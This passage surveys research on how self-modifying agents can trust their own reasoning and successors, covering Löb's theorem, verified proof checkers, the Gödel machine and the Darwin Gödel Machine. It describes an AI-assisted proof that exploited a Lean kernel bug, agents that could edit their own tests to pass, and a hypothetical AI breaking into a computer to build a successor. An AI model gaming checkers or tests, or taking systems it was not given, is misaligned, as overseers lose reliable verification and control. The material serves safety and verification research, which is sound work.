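A different approach starts from the informal arguments mathematicians use when they have no proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and gives a best guess at the statement's probability. The estimator should treat two things as independent unless an argument shows that they are related.

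For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N, and so infinitely many in all. The same reasoning gives infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. An estimator should change its answer when this fact is pointed out.

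An estimator of this kind might be able to trust itself without running into Löb's theorem. Löb's proof assumes □φ → φ, uses it to prove the sentence L, and then applies D1 to get □L. If the estimator only considers □φ → φ very likely, it has good reason to expect L but no proof of it, so D1 does not apply and the argument stops before it reaches φ. The estimator could then consider its methods reliable in general, and revise this opinion if it met an argument against it.

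So far, this is only a possibility. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, including respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator with all six. They also expect that a valid new argument will sometimes make an estimate worse, so even a good estimator might not always become more accurate as it considers more arguments.

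Another problem for an agent that wants to be 99.99% sure before it opens a valve is that the estimator's probabilities do not include the chance that the estimator has overlooked an argument. For example, it would have given probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1 until someone pointed out that one of the two is always even.

### Evidence of evidence

The 2014 forum post *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* proposes treating proofs as weighted evidence. A proof of a sentence counts for it, a proof of its negation counts against it, and each extra binary digit of length halves a proof's weight. If the only evidence is one proof of φ and a refutation that is 10 digits longer, φ gets probability 1024/1025, or about 0.999. The method therefore gives sensible answers even in an inconsistent system, where every sentence has both a proof and a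 refutation.

To deal with self-trust, the post also counts evidence that φ has a high probability as evidence for φ. A record that someone has proved φ could then support φ directly. One commenter objected that strong evidence of strong evidence for a claim is not necessarily strong evidence for the claim. The author replied that strengths multiply at each step, so evidence of strength 0.9 for a probability of 0.9 counts as 0.81.

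Multiplying the strengths of the links makes long chains of testimony weaker, but it does not fully meet the objection. Multiplication works only if each link supports the claim to some degree, and a link might not support it at all. For example, a report of strong evidence is worthless if it comes from someone who only reports forgeries. Multiplication also doesn't weaken links of strength 1, which are the ones that matter for Löb's theorem. Another commenter suspected that the theorem would be a problem for the proposal in that case. The author answered that the usual notion of consistency does not apply to a method designed to work in inconsistent systems.

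### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would want to change itself, rather than whether its beliefs are true. They define one agent as trusting another, such as its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They call their results mathematical sketches.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, given the probabilities it had then. Its memories count as observations, so in the chemical plant, "φ is on the list" is an observation and opening valve 3 is one possible response.

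One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how its code works. The agent then never does better by rewriting its code than by keeping it and behaving as the rewritten agent would. This proves that the agent trusts itself, but only because Friday's agent has already worked out everything Saturday's agent might do. The Vingean principle requires trust without such predictions.

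UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, when the response is needed, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a button twice and forgets its first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other try, red is the better choice on this one. It may then press red both times, in which case it would have done better to rewrite itself beforehand. Demski and colleagues assume in one theorem that such failures never happen, but they find this assumption unsatisfying as an account of self-trust.

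Their main theorem for UDT 1.0 has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. It makes five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force further modifications.
- Making the modification is worth the same as only pretending to make it and later responding in the new way anyway.
- The agent expects that a later self that picks its part of the best combination of actions will achieve at least the value of that combination.
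- The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination.
- The agent is certain that it decides by UDT 1.0, although it need not know what it will decide.

Suppose Friday's agent considers rewiring how Saturday's agent responds to the list. By fairness, this is worth no more than leaving the code alone and having Saturday's agent choose the best response available. Friday's agent knows the rule Saturday's agent will use and expects it to find the best response, so Friday's agent has no reason to prefer the rewiring.

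This satisfies the Vingean principle, but Demski and colleagues point out that the assumption about the best combination is very strong. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem also needs probabilities that can describe themselves. The 2013 system could supply them, but no computer could run it.

The theorem also does not determine what the agent does in a tie, since it shows only that rewriting is never strictly better. And it does not show that stored theorems are true. An agent that started out convinced that its list of theorems was full of errors could be just as content with a later self that ignored the list.

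Demski and colleagues want to replace the agent's starting probabilities with those of a logical inductor. However, UDT relies on early beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Also, a complete description of the inductor's probabilities on a given day is too long a sentence for the inductor to assign a probability to on that day. Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to assign probabilities to these long sentences. If the inductor is given its full list of probabilities for a later day, it adopts them. If it is given the lists for two later days, such as Friday and Saturday, it adopts Saturday's.

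Eisenstat's conditions still allow an inductor to be certain that its prices will never change, which defeats the purpose. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions would lead to a more realistic theorem about self-trust that covers agents still working out the consequences of what they know.

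## Fifth position: assume the logic and verify the code

Three different faults could put a false sentence on the agent's list of stored theorems:

- Logic: T proves something false.
- Code: the proof checker accepts a string that is not a proof in T.
- Record: something other than the checker added the entry, or changed it later.

The agent in the chemical plant dealt with the code and the record by reading its own program, and so established □φ. It could not take the step from □φ to φ, which depends on the logic.

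The fifth position is that the agent should verify the code and the record, and assume that the logic is sound. A designer who lets the agent open valves based on new proofs in T already relies on T, so the assumption adds no new risk. A proof can also rule out errors in the code. "The checker accepts only proofs in T" is a statement about a program, and T can prove it by showing that the program applies each rule correctly.

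If the agent assumes T is sound by adding T's soundness schema to its axioms, it reasons in T+1 and has the same difficulty with T+1. If only the designer makes the assumption, the agent still reasons in T and uses its list because the designer built the agent to do so.

### Theorems without proofs

Mathematicians and engineers already use software that keeps theorems and throws away their proofs. A proof assistant is a program that helps its user write a formal proof and then checks it. Many proof assistants follow a design named after Edinburgh LCF, a prover from the 1970s. In this design, "theorem" is a type of data that only a small part of the program, the trusted kernel, can create.

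Each function in the kernel applies one rule of inference. For example, one function takes the theorems "p if and only if q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". The rest of the program can search for proofs in any way, but it has to call these functions to get a theorem. A bug outside the kernel can make a search fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison compares this to an operating system, where only the kernel may run in privileged mode.

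The kernel checks each step as the user's program makes it, then discards the proof and keeps the theorem as an object whose type shows that it was proved. When the user needs the theorem later, the kernel uses it as a premise.

The type protects a theorem only while the program is running. If the agent saves φ to disk and shuts down, some function must later turn the text back into a theorem object without a proof. That function must belong to the kernel, and the agent must also trust every program that can write to the file. Alternatively, as Harrison notes, one can easily make an LCF kernel output its steps as a proof that a separate program can check.

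### HOL Light in HOL Light

HOL Light is an LCF-style prover for higher-order logic (HOL), which allows general statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects. Its kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml code. Earlier HOL provers had errors in both the logic and the code. One version had an unsound rule for definitions, and others implemented sound rules incorrectly.

Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. By Gödel's second theorem, HOL can't prove itself consistent, so Harrison proved two results close to that one:

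- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one extra axiom proves that ordinary HOL is consistent.

Both proofs interpret each type in HOL as a set. There are two basic types, truth values and "individuals", and for any two types there is a type of functions from one to the other. Without the axiom of infinity, one individual is enough. There are two truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, and 16 functions from those four to truth values. Every type is then finite, so one infinite set can contain them all, and ordinary HOL has an infinite set. Harrison then showed that each of the ten rules of inference derives only true sentences from true sentences. Since "false" isn't true, HOL without the axiom of infinity doesn't prove it.

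With the axiom of infinity, there are infinitely many individuals, still more sets of individuals, still more sets of those sets, and so on. HOL can't prove that any one set is large enough to hold all of these, so the extra axiom states that one is. Few mathematicians would object to this axiom, because standard set theory proves that such a set exists.

In each case, the system used for the proof is stronger than the system the proof is about, as on the ladder. But the proofs also cover most of the code. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables. These bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so even the proof about the weaker system would have exposed them.

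For example, take a function whose input is a truth value called x and whose output is a different variable, also called x, of an unspecified type. If we specify that the second x is a truth value too, the function should still ignore its input. But a carelessly written program then treats the two variables as the same, and the function appears to return its input. HOL Light avoids this by renaming a variable. The code for this is complicated, and Harrison was pleased to have finally confirmed that the method is correct.

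The verification had gaps. Harrison translated the OCaml code into logic by hand and left out the rules for definitions. HOL Light's protection of theorems also had a known weakness, because OCaml then let programs alter strings in place. Code outside the kernel could therefore change the names inside a finished theorem.

### Candle and its output channel

Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes a theorem that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem covers the whole system, down to the machine code the processor runs, which removes the gap between Harrison's model and the real program.

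In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar did the verification in HOL4, a different prover for the same logic. Their soundness proof for HOL still had to assume a universe of sets large enough to interpret all its types, because HOL4 can't prove that one exists without a further axiom.

Candle's theorem also covers the record, but only what appears on a special output channel that the kernel controls, because a user's program can print anything, including text that looks like a theorem. The chemical plant could likewise keep a list that accepts entries only from such a channel. Candle's guarantee ends at the channel, and a C function that users can edit then passes the output to a screen or a file.

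Changing the kernel means extending the proof. Abrahamsson and Myreen did this in *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle* when they added a kernel function that speeds up calculation.

### From provable to true

Candle's theorem guarantees that any formula Candle proves is true in every interpretation of HOL. The agent still has to get from the truth of a coded formula in a set-theoretic model to the conclusion that valve 3 is safe. Fallenstein and Kumar automated this step in HOL4 in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015).

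They distinguish the "outer" HOL, in which the user reasons, from the "inner" HOL, which the outer one describes as a system of strings and rules. For a sentence φ, the argument has three steps:

1. The soundness theorem shows that if the inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in every model of the inner HOL.
2. The tool builds one particular model in which the symbols in φ mean the same as they do outside. It then proves that φ is true in this model exactly when φ holds.
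3. So if the inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

The result is an instance of the soundness schema for HOL: if the inner HOL proves φ, then φ. The tool can produce an instance for almost any sentence φ, even a false one, because the conditional only matters if the inner HOL proves φ. An agent with this tool could accept φ given a record that HOL proved it.

The outer HOL has to assume more than the inner one. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size that can't be reached from smaller sizes by forming sets of subsets or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The assumption is stronger than a model of HOL requires, and standard set theory can't prove it, but set theorists study it widely.

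A proof in the inner HOL can't use the same assumption. To accept proofs that assume n inaccessible cardinals, the outer HOL must assume n + 1. If the agent has a record that φ was proved assuming n cardinals, it can therefore conclude φ only by assuming n + 1.

Fallenstein and Kumar then adapted the ladder to a program that can replace itself, such as an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. Let C(t) mean that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and every version that later replaces it behave safely for t updates. The system installs version v only if it has a proof in HOL that, for every t, C(t) implies Safe(t, v).

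Given such a proof, their reflection principle lets us conclude that, for every t, C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). The original version is safe for t + 1 updates if it behaves safely until its first update and every version it would install is safe for t updates. So if C(t + 1) holds, the original version is safe for t + 1 updates. The proof uses up one cardinal, but each update leaves one fewer update to cover, much as with T_κ. A new version can use the same principle to justify its own updates.

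The user at the start still has to assume C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show how to satisfy this using a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption that is also common in set theory. They implemented the reflection principle but left building a working self-replacing system for later.

### Coq in Coq and Lean in Lean

Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean are proof assistants based on dependent type theory. In both, a proof is a kind of program whose type is the theorem it proves, and the kernel checks the proof by checking that the program has that type.

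The MetaRocq project formalises Rocq's theory in Rocq and provides a verified kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) explains that MetaRocq's proof depends on every computation in the theory eventually stopping. MetaRocq has to assume this because Rocq can't prove it about itself. If every computation stops, one could simplify any proof of "false" until no steps remain, but no fully simplified proof of "false" exists. Termination would therefore imply that Rocq is consistent, which Rocq can't prove, by Gödel's theorem. The work still had a practical benefit, because the team found a bug in Rocq itself while formalising a property of its typing rules.

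The same assumption would be false for Lean, because some computations in its theory never stop. Carneiro's Lean4Lean, a proof checker for Lean written in Lean, therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions. This limit can make it reject a valid proof, but not accept an invalid one. Lean4Lean can still check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, though it takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel.

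Carneiro verified the main type-checking functions, but the result depends on several unproved statements. One is that any two types of the same expression are equal in Lean's sense. Carneiro's earlier proof of this turned out to have an error. The verification also does not yet cover adding new declarations to Lean's library, or inductive types, such as lists and trees, which one defines by stating how to build their members.

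The consistency of the logic needs a separate argument. Carneiro's earlier work proved Lean 3 consistent, assuming that standard set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is consistent. Lean 4 has new features that this proof does not directly cover, and *Lean4Lean: Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026) notes that nobody has yet formalised the soundness proof.

Even a partial verification can find errors. For each expression, Lean stores a short summary that records whether the expression contains certain variables. Carneiro tried to prove that the kernel used these summaries correctly and could not. In an expression nested about 17 million levels deep, the summary overflowed. The program printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which means "no variables". The kernel then treated an expression that depended on a variable as constant, which made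 it possible to derive a contradiction.

The Lean developers changed the program so that it crashes instead. Carneiro's verification still relies on a simplified description of the summary that is false for huge expressions. No running program can reach expressions that large, but Lean's logic can't exclude them. One could in principle derive anything from the false description, so a reader has to trust that Carneiro doesn't misuse it in the verification.

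### When the checker itself is faulty

A faulty checker might accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison gave two replies to this objection. First, it would be surprising if a bug that nobody had noticed anywhere else happened to affect this particular proof. Second, HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle, a prover with a similar logic but such a different internal design that it is unlikely to have the same bugs.

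In slides for the same work, Harrison also described a common view that bugs in provers are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. That is reasonable when people write proofs they believe are correct. But on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, who had worked on both HOL reflection and Candle, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that Lean's kernel accepted.

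The disproof was invalid. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check one part of certain inductive types. An ill-formed expression there allowed a proof of "false". The fault was in the code, not in Lean's logic, and the developers fixed it within an hour of receiving a report.

An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the proof. It did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, which let it accept the expression hidden there. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

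This weakens Harrison's first reply for an agent that searches for its own proofs. An agent that tries millions of candidates and keeps whatever its checker accepts is in effect searching for bugs in the checker too. If the sentence it is trying to prove is false, only a bug can make the checker accept a proof. One of the sentences it would try to prove is that its own checker is correct.

Independent checkers still help, because a false proof has to get past all of them. But someone who can choose the proof can combine a different bug in each checker, so multiplying the checkers' accidental failure rates underestimates the risk. Checkers may also share a bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean is not really independent, since it derives from the official kernel, and Lean4Lean did share the bug behind the Collatz disproof. That bug was in the handling of inductive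 types, which Carneiro had not yet verified. However, Lean's release notes describe another false proof that the official kernel and nanoda both accepted, but that the developers believe Lean4Lean would reject.

Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on 97 invalid proofs. In late November 2026, it listed 36 entries, including variants of the same program. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof, while the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean accepted none. The checkers are all meant to implement the same logic, so their agreement is evidence about the code, not about whether the logic is sound.

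An agent also has to protect its checker from other programs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a bug, found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, that a malicious program could exploit if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The notes add that such a program could already get bad proofs accepted in more direct ways. The developers therefore recommend checking untrusted proofs separately.

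Separate checking requires the agent to keep its proofs, which may take less storage and processor time than expected. The arena's file for Mathlib is 5.9 gigabytes. The official kernel checks it in about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest entry takes about one minute. If someone finds a bug in the checker, the agent can also run a corrected version on every stored proof, whereas an agent that kept only the theorems would have to doubt everything the faulty version accepted.

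### Reflective trust with a fixed logic

Under the fifth position, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent no longer has to give up PA+2. It only has to prove that its program is a correct prover for PA+2. PA can prove facts of this kind, so the agent can read its code, endorse it and keep it, and can still prove the hydra theorem.

This is weaker than reflective trust, because the agent endorses the program without showing that its conclusions are true. An agent that reasons in PA* can also prove that its code implements PA* correctly. No inspection of its code will reveal a fault, and it will go on believing that arithmetic is inconsistent.

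Milawa, a prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, applies a similar standard to its successors. A user can replace the whole proof checker by supplying a proof that the old checker could also prove everything the new one accepts. The new checker may be much faster, and users can keep replacing the checker without ever moving to a weaker logic. But since the new checker can't prove anything that the old one couldn't, it can't adopt stronger axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest instead requiring a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true. That would allow stronger axioms, but the old checker would need assumptions strong enough to prove the new logic sound.

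## Sixth position: an agent does not need to prove itself trustworthy

People rely on their own reasoning every day without a proof that it is reliable. According to the sixth position, an agent can do the same, and the demand that it prove itself trustworthy is a mistake.

### Successors as an ordinary estimate

Paul Christiano makes the fullest case for this position in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. The problem is how to build an agent that pursues a goal, is willing to modify itself, and very probably pursues the same goal afterwards. Christiano doubts that anyone needs to solve it separately or in advance.

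Christiano imagines an agent A that shares our values and can estimate any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we can. If A considers building an agent B, it can estimate how well things would go if B existed, as it would any other quantity. If A estimates as well as a person, its guess won't be predictably too high or too low, so it will give B's existence the right weight. It doesn't need a general principle that B's conclusions are true. Christiano infers that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that they could otherwise leave it to a human-level AI.

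One objection is that a long series of rewrites requires near-certainty about each one. Christiano replies that an AI with our values and accurate probabilities would take exactly the risks we would want it to take. He grants that such an AI might have to reject many useful changes while less careful competitors raced ahead. But it could also do the work needed to become more confident, and he thinks we would save little time by starting that work now. He expects tens of important changes rather than billions, because ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency by more than 13, which makes the earlier work obsolete. Older versions can also monitor their successors at work.

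If he is right about the number of changes, T+100 has enough levels for all of them. It would still have too few for an agent that uses up a level every time it justifies leaving its code unchanged.

Christiano also argues that bugs are hardest to rule out when an adversary is looking for rare cases, and that AI design generally has no adversary. The closest thing he can think of is an AI's own drive to maximise its goals, which he considers different. The false proof of the Collatz conjecture suggests that the difference is smaller than he thought.

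Another objection is that mistakes about what counts as valid reasoning could become permanent. If the designers leave out a valid pattern of reasoning, the first AI may regard it as an error and build successors that reject it too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent similarly loses the hydra theorem when it retreats from PA+2. Christiano answers that a good predictor will adopt any pattern of reasoning that leads to correct predictions, at least as suggestive evidence. He thinks people trust themselves for a similar reason, having seen how often they are right.

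An agent should therefore treat its own judgement like a wise colleague's, as strong evidence, but revise it if new information outweighs it. Suppose an agent discovers that it gives a probability of 49 per cent to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50 per cent". It now knows that the sentence was true when it checked, so it raises that probability.

Christiano concedes that nobody knows how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or how it could deduce that a reasoning process's output is evidence without relying on a track record or an axiom. He also agrees that self-reference could be a useful test case for theories of reasoning under uncertainty. These concessions matter for the chemical plant, where the agent wants to know how much to trust a record of its own reasoning. The argument shows that an agent with human-level judgement wouldn't need a separate theory of self-trust,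 but it doesn't explain how to build that judgement.

### Assuming one's own sanity

A commenter under *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* argues that the Löbian obstacle is the old question "how can I know that I'm not insane?" Nobody can know this, the commenter says, and the theorems of Gödel and Löb merely restate the fact formally. People assume that they are sane and get by, so an AI could too.

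The post's author replies that, by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't include this assumption about itself. An agent that only proves theorems and acts on them doesn't need the assumption. The difficulty starts when an AI called Lucy considers creating a smarter Lucy2, whose actions Lucy can't predict one by one.

A looser rule for self-modification would again need a boundary between Lucy and the rest of the world. For example, Lucy might break into a more powerful computer and program it to be Lucy2.

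The commenter objected that this argument would apply even if Lucy never changed its code, because its later selves will have different memories, and an AI that can't trust its later selves can't plan. The author partly agreed. If an anvil is falling towards Lucy, Lucy can't reason that it should dodge because it will do good things later. The author suggested letting Lucy take any action that is the first step of a sequence of actions it can prove good. Lucy would then dodge an anvil that threatened its current plan, but it still wouldn't dodge one just because the world is better with Lucy in it.

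The sanity argument justifies an agent that simply uses its list of stored theorems. But an engineer who assumes she is sane still has to decide whether a new machine is safe to switch on, and she can't infer that from her own sanity.

### Belief outside the logic

The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* tries to make the assumption harmless by keeping it out of the logic. A logic consists of rules for manipulating symbols. To apply it, an agent also needs a map from the symbols to things in its environment, and the logic is sound only relative to such a map. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can follow its logic perfectly and still be wrong about the game.

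Every agent that acts on its reasoning relies on the map being right, but no proof in L can show that it is. The post calls the belief that the map is right metalogical. The agent starts out less than certain of this belief, tests it against experience, and changes L or the map when they fail. The belief covers any proof in L, no matter who produced it, so the agent in the chemical plant could use Friday's theorem for the same reason that it uses a new one.

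A commenter objected that L and the belief together form a stronger system, L′. L′ endorses L but not itself, so the agent can trust reasoners that use L but not reasoners that share its metalogical belief, including itself. The author replied that the agent only needs its assistant to produce valid proofs in L, and that the assistant's other beliefs don't matter. The commenter then asked what the agent would do differently. The author answered that its reasoning stays the same, but we stop requiring it to prove that its map is sound.

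This works for an assistant that only proves theorems, but not for a chain of successors. The proposal is in effect the first step of the ladder, from T to T+1. A parent that believes L is sound can approve a child that uses only L, but that child can't approve another like itself. This obstacle remains even if everyone agrees about what the symbols mean, so doubts about the map are a separate issue.

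### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that must find a proof before it rewrites its own code. The machine runs two programs side by side. One acts in the world by any ordinary method. The other searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search. When it finds both, the machine runs the replacement, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

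The machine's axioms specify how each of its hardware instructions changes its memory, what the memory contained at the start, how the environment may respond, and how rewards and costs determine utility. The axioms are stored in the memory they describe, but this is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

The searcher builds proofs with a fixed set of instructions, none of which lets it add an unjustified line. Two of these instructions recreate the situation in the chemical plant. One deletes a theorem to free storage, so later steps can't use it. The other reads part of the memory and adds a theorem stating that those bits had those values at that time. Suppose the machine copies φ elsewhere and then deletes it from the proof. It can later prove that the copy exists and, from the description of its own code, that φ had a proof, but no instruction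 lets it derive φ from these facts.

Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something better. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but its argument infers that switching is better from the machine's proof that it is. Consistency doesn't justify this inference in general, because a consistent system such as PA* can prove falsehoods. The designer therefore has to assume that the axioms are sound. The machine can act without this assumption because its code makes it switch when it finds a proof.

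An agent does need a similar proof when it evaluates its successors. Schmidhuber, asked what prevents later rewrites from being destructive, answers that the proof for the first rewrite must already account for all the later ones. But if the new program will also rewrite itself whenever it finds a suitable proof, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle. It can show that every later rewrite will come with a proof of benefit, but not that the rewrite will be beneficial.

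This problem seems to arise even in one of Schmidhuber's easy examples, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, because finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good. He accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, and says that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But here, people who believe the axioms are sound have a good reason to accept the faster searcher.

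Schmidhuber also describes a version for unreliable hardware, in which theorems hold only with some probability. If a prediction made with a probability below 1 fails, the failure doesn't contradict the axioms. This version can therefore handle surprising observations, but it doesn't determine how far the machine should trust its own later proofs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, an extra tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

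Their system, the DGM, starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the code. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
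3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, up to 200 for the strongest candidates on one of the two benchmarks.
4. The agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which are fixes to real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the SWE-bench run had not used. With that model, the first agent scored 19 per cent and the best one 59.5 per cent.

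Many changes made things worse. Some agents lost the ability to edit code, and the system discarded them. Even in the best agent's line of descent, the score dropped twice, at rounds 4 and 56. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent built on the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon levelled off. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

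The DGM avoids Löb's theorem because it tests each new agent on some tasks instead of inferring that the agent's beliefs are true, but the scores can mislead. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run but only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Picking the best of many agents by their scores on a small sample tends to produce a gap like this.

Tests are also a weak guide to rare failures. The agent in the chemical plant needed to be about 99.99 per cent sure that opening the valve was safe. To be 95 per cent confident that a new version fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the agent would need to run about 30,000 tests that resemble real use, without a failure. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolation with time limits, but they warn that repeated self-improvement could amplify misaligned behaviour if a benchmark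 leaves out safety.

The system also depends on tests and on rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, none of which its agents can change. These fixed parts are much like the trusted kernel of a proof checker. Later systems make more of the process adjustable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system from the same year whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. An agent that could also edit its tests might pass them without improving.

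The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the DGM's successors, changes the search to judge an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This is an empirical counterpart to Schmidhuber's requirement that a proof take all later rewrites into account. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), the agents improve by sharing experience.

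### Can an outsider certify a self-modifying agent?

If an agent can't vouch for its own future, perhaps someone else can. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can determine whether a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself. The result depends heavily on these definitions:

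- A safety property P is a set of functions, and a program is safe if the function it computes is in P. Safety therefore depends only on the program's output for every possible input.
- A transition operator Φ is a computable rule that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x).
- Φ is semantically well-defined if programs that compute the same function always have next versions that compute the same function.
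- Φ is disruptive if it makes at least one safe program unsafe, and if a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe next version.

The theorem states that, for any such P and Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program x whether x and Φ(x) have the same status (both safe or both unsafe). The proof uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide a property of the functions that programs compute unless all programs have it or none do. Having the same status as the next version is such a property because Φ is semantically well-defined. The program that never outputs anything has this property and the safe program that becomes unsafe does not, so Rice's theorem applies.

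Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if we know x is safe, no algorithm can decide whether Φ(x) will be, but this doesn't follow. In his own example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ removes every answer except the one for input 0. Φ(x) is therefore never safe, and the only hard question is whether x is.

The conclusion does hold for some other choices. Suppose a program is safe if it gives an answer for input 0, and the next version of x, Φ(x), treats each input n as x treats n + 1. Then Φ(x) is safe exactly when x gives an answer for input 1. Even when x is known to answer for input 0, no algorithm can decide for every such x whether Φ(x) is safe.

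But the definitions exclude most of the agents that the Löbian obstacle concerns. An agent that reads its own source code and looks for proofs about it may change in a way that depends on how the code is written. Two such agents could behave identically now and still turn into agents that behave differently, so their Φ is not semantically well-defined.

The designer can also choose Φ. If T is sound and an agent installs a new version only when it has a proof in T that the version is safe, every later version is safe. The designer can know this without an algorithm that works for every possible program. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar requirement and counts it as a sacrifice, because the agent must give up safe actions whose proofs are too long.

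His results about testing apply more directly to systems like the DGM. He constructs a sequence of programs in which program number t behaves correctly on inputs 0 to t and incorrectly on all others. If the tests at stage t cover only inputs 0 to t, every version gets a perfect score but is unsafe. He doesn't suggest that this is likely to happen by accident, but the example shows that passing tests at every stage doesn't guarantee safety.

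### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Another result compares an AI system with the people who trust it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 FORC conference, prove that no system can have all three of the qualities in the title. They define them as follows:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know".
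- A system is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

The proof is a version of Gödel's argument. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always halt. A program G takes as input a program P and a record of a run of A. If the record is a valid run in which A concludes that P always halts, G runs P on this same input and outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise, G halts immediately.

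If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly determined that P halts. But A can never determine that G halts. If it did, we could give G its own code and the record of that run, and G would then have to output something different from its own output. So A must return "don't know" for G, while people who assume that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that G halts.

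These people know no more mathematics than A, but they also assume that A is accurate. This assumption is like a soundness schema for A and puts them one level above A on the ladder. Panigrahy and Sharan note that one could improve A so that it solves the problem of G, but that the improved system would face a new version of the same problem. They stress that they do not claim human reasoning is superior in general. If a program could reproduce a person's reasoning, and that person were accurate and trusted by others, the same proof would show that the person lacked "human-level reasoning" in this sense.

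A system fails the definition if it leaves even one problem unsolved. It could solve every problem anyone cares about and still not count as human-level because of G.

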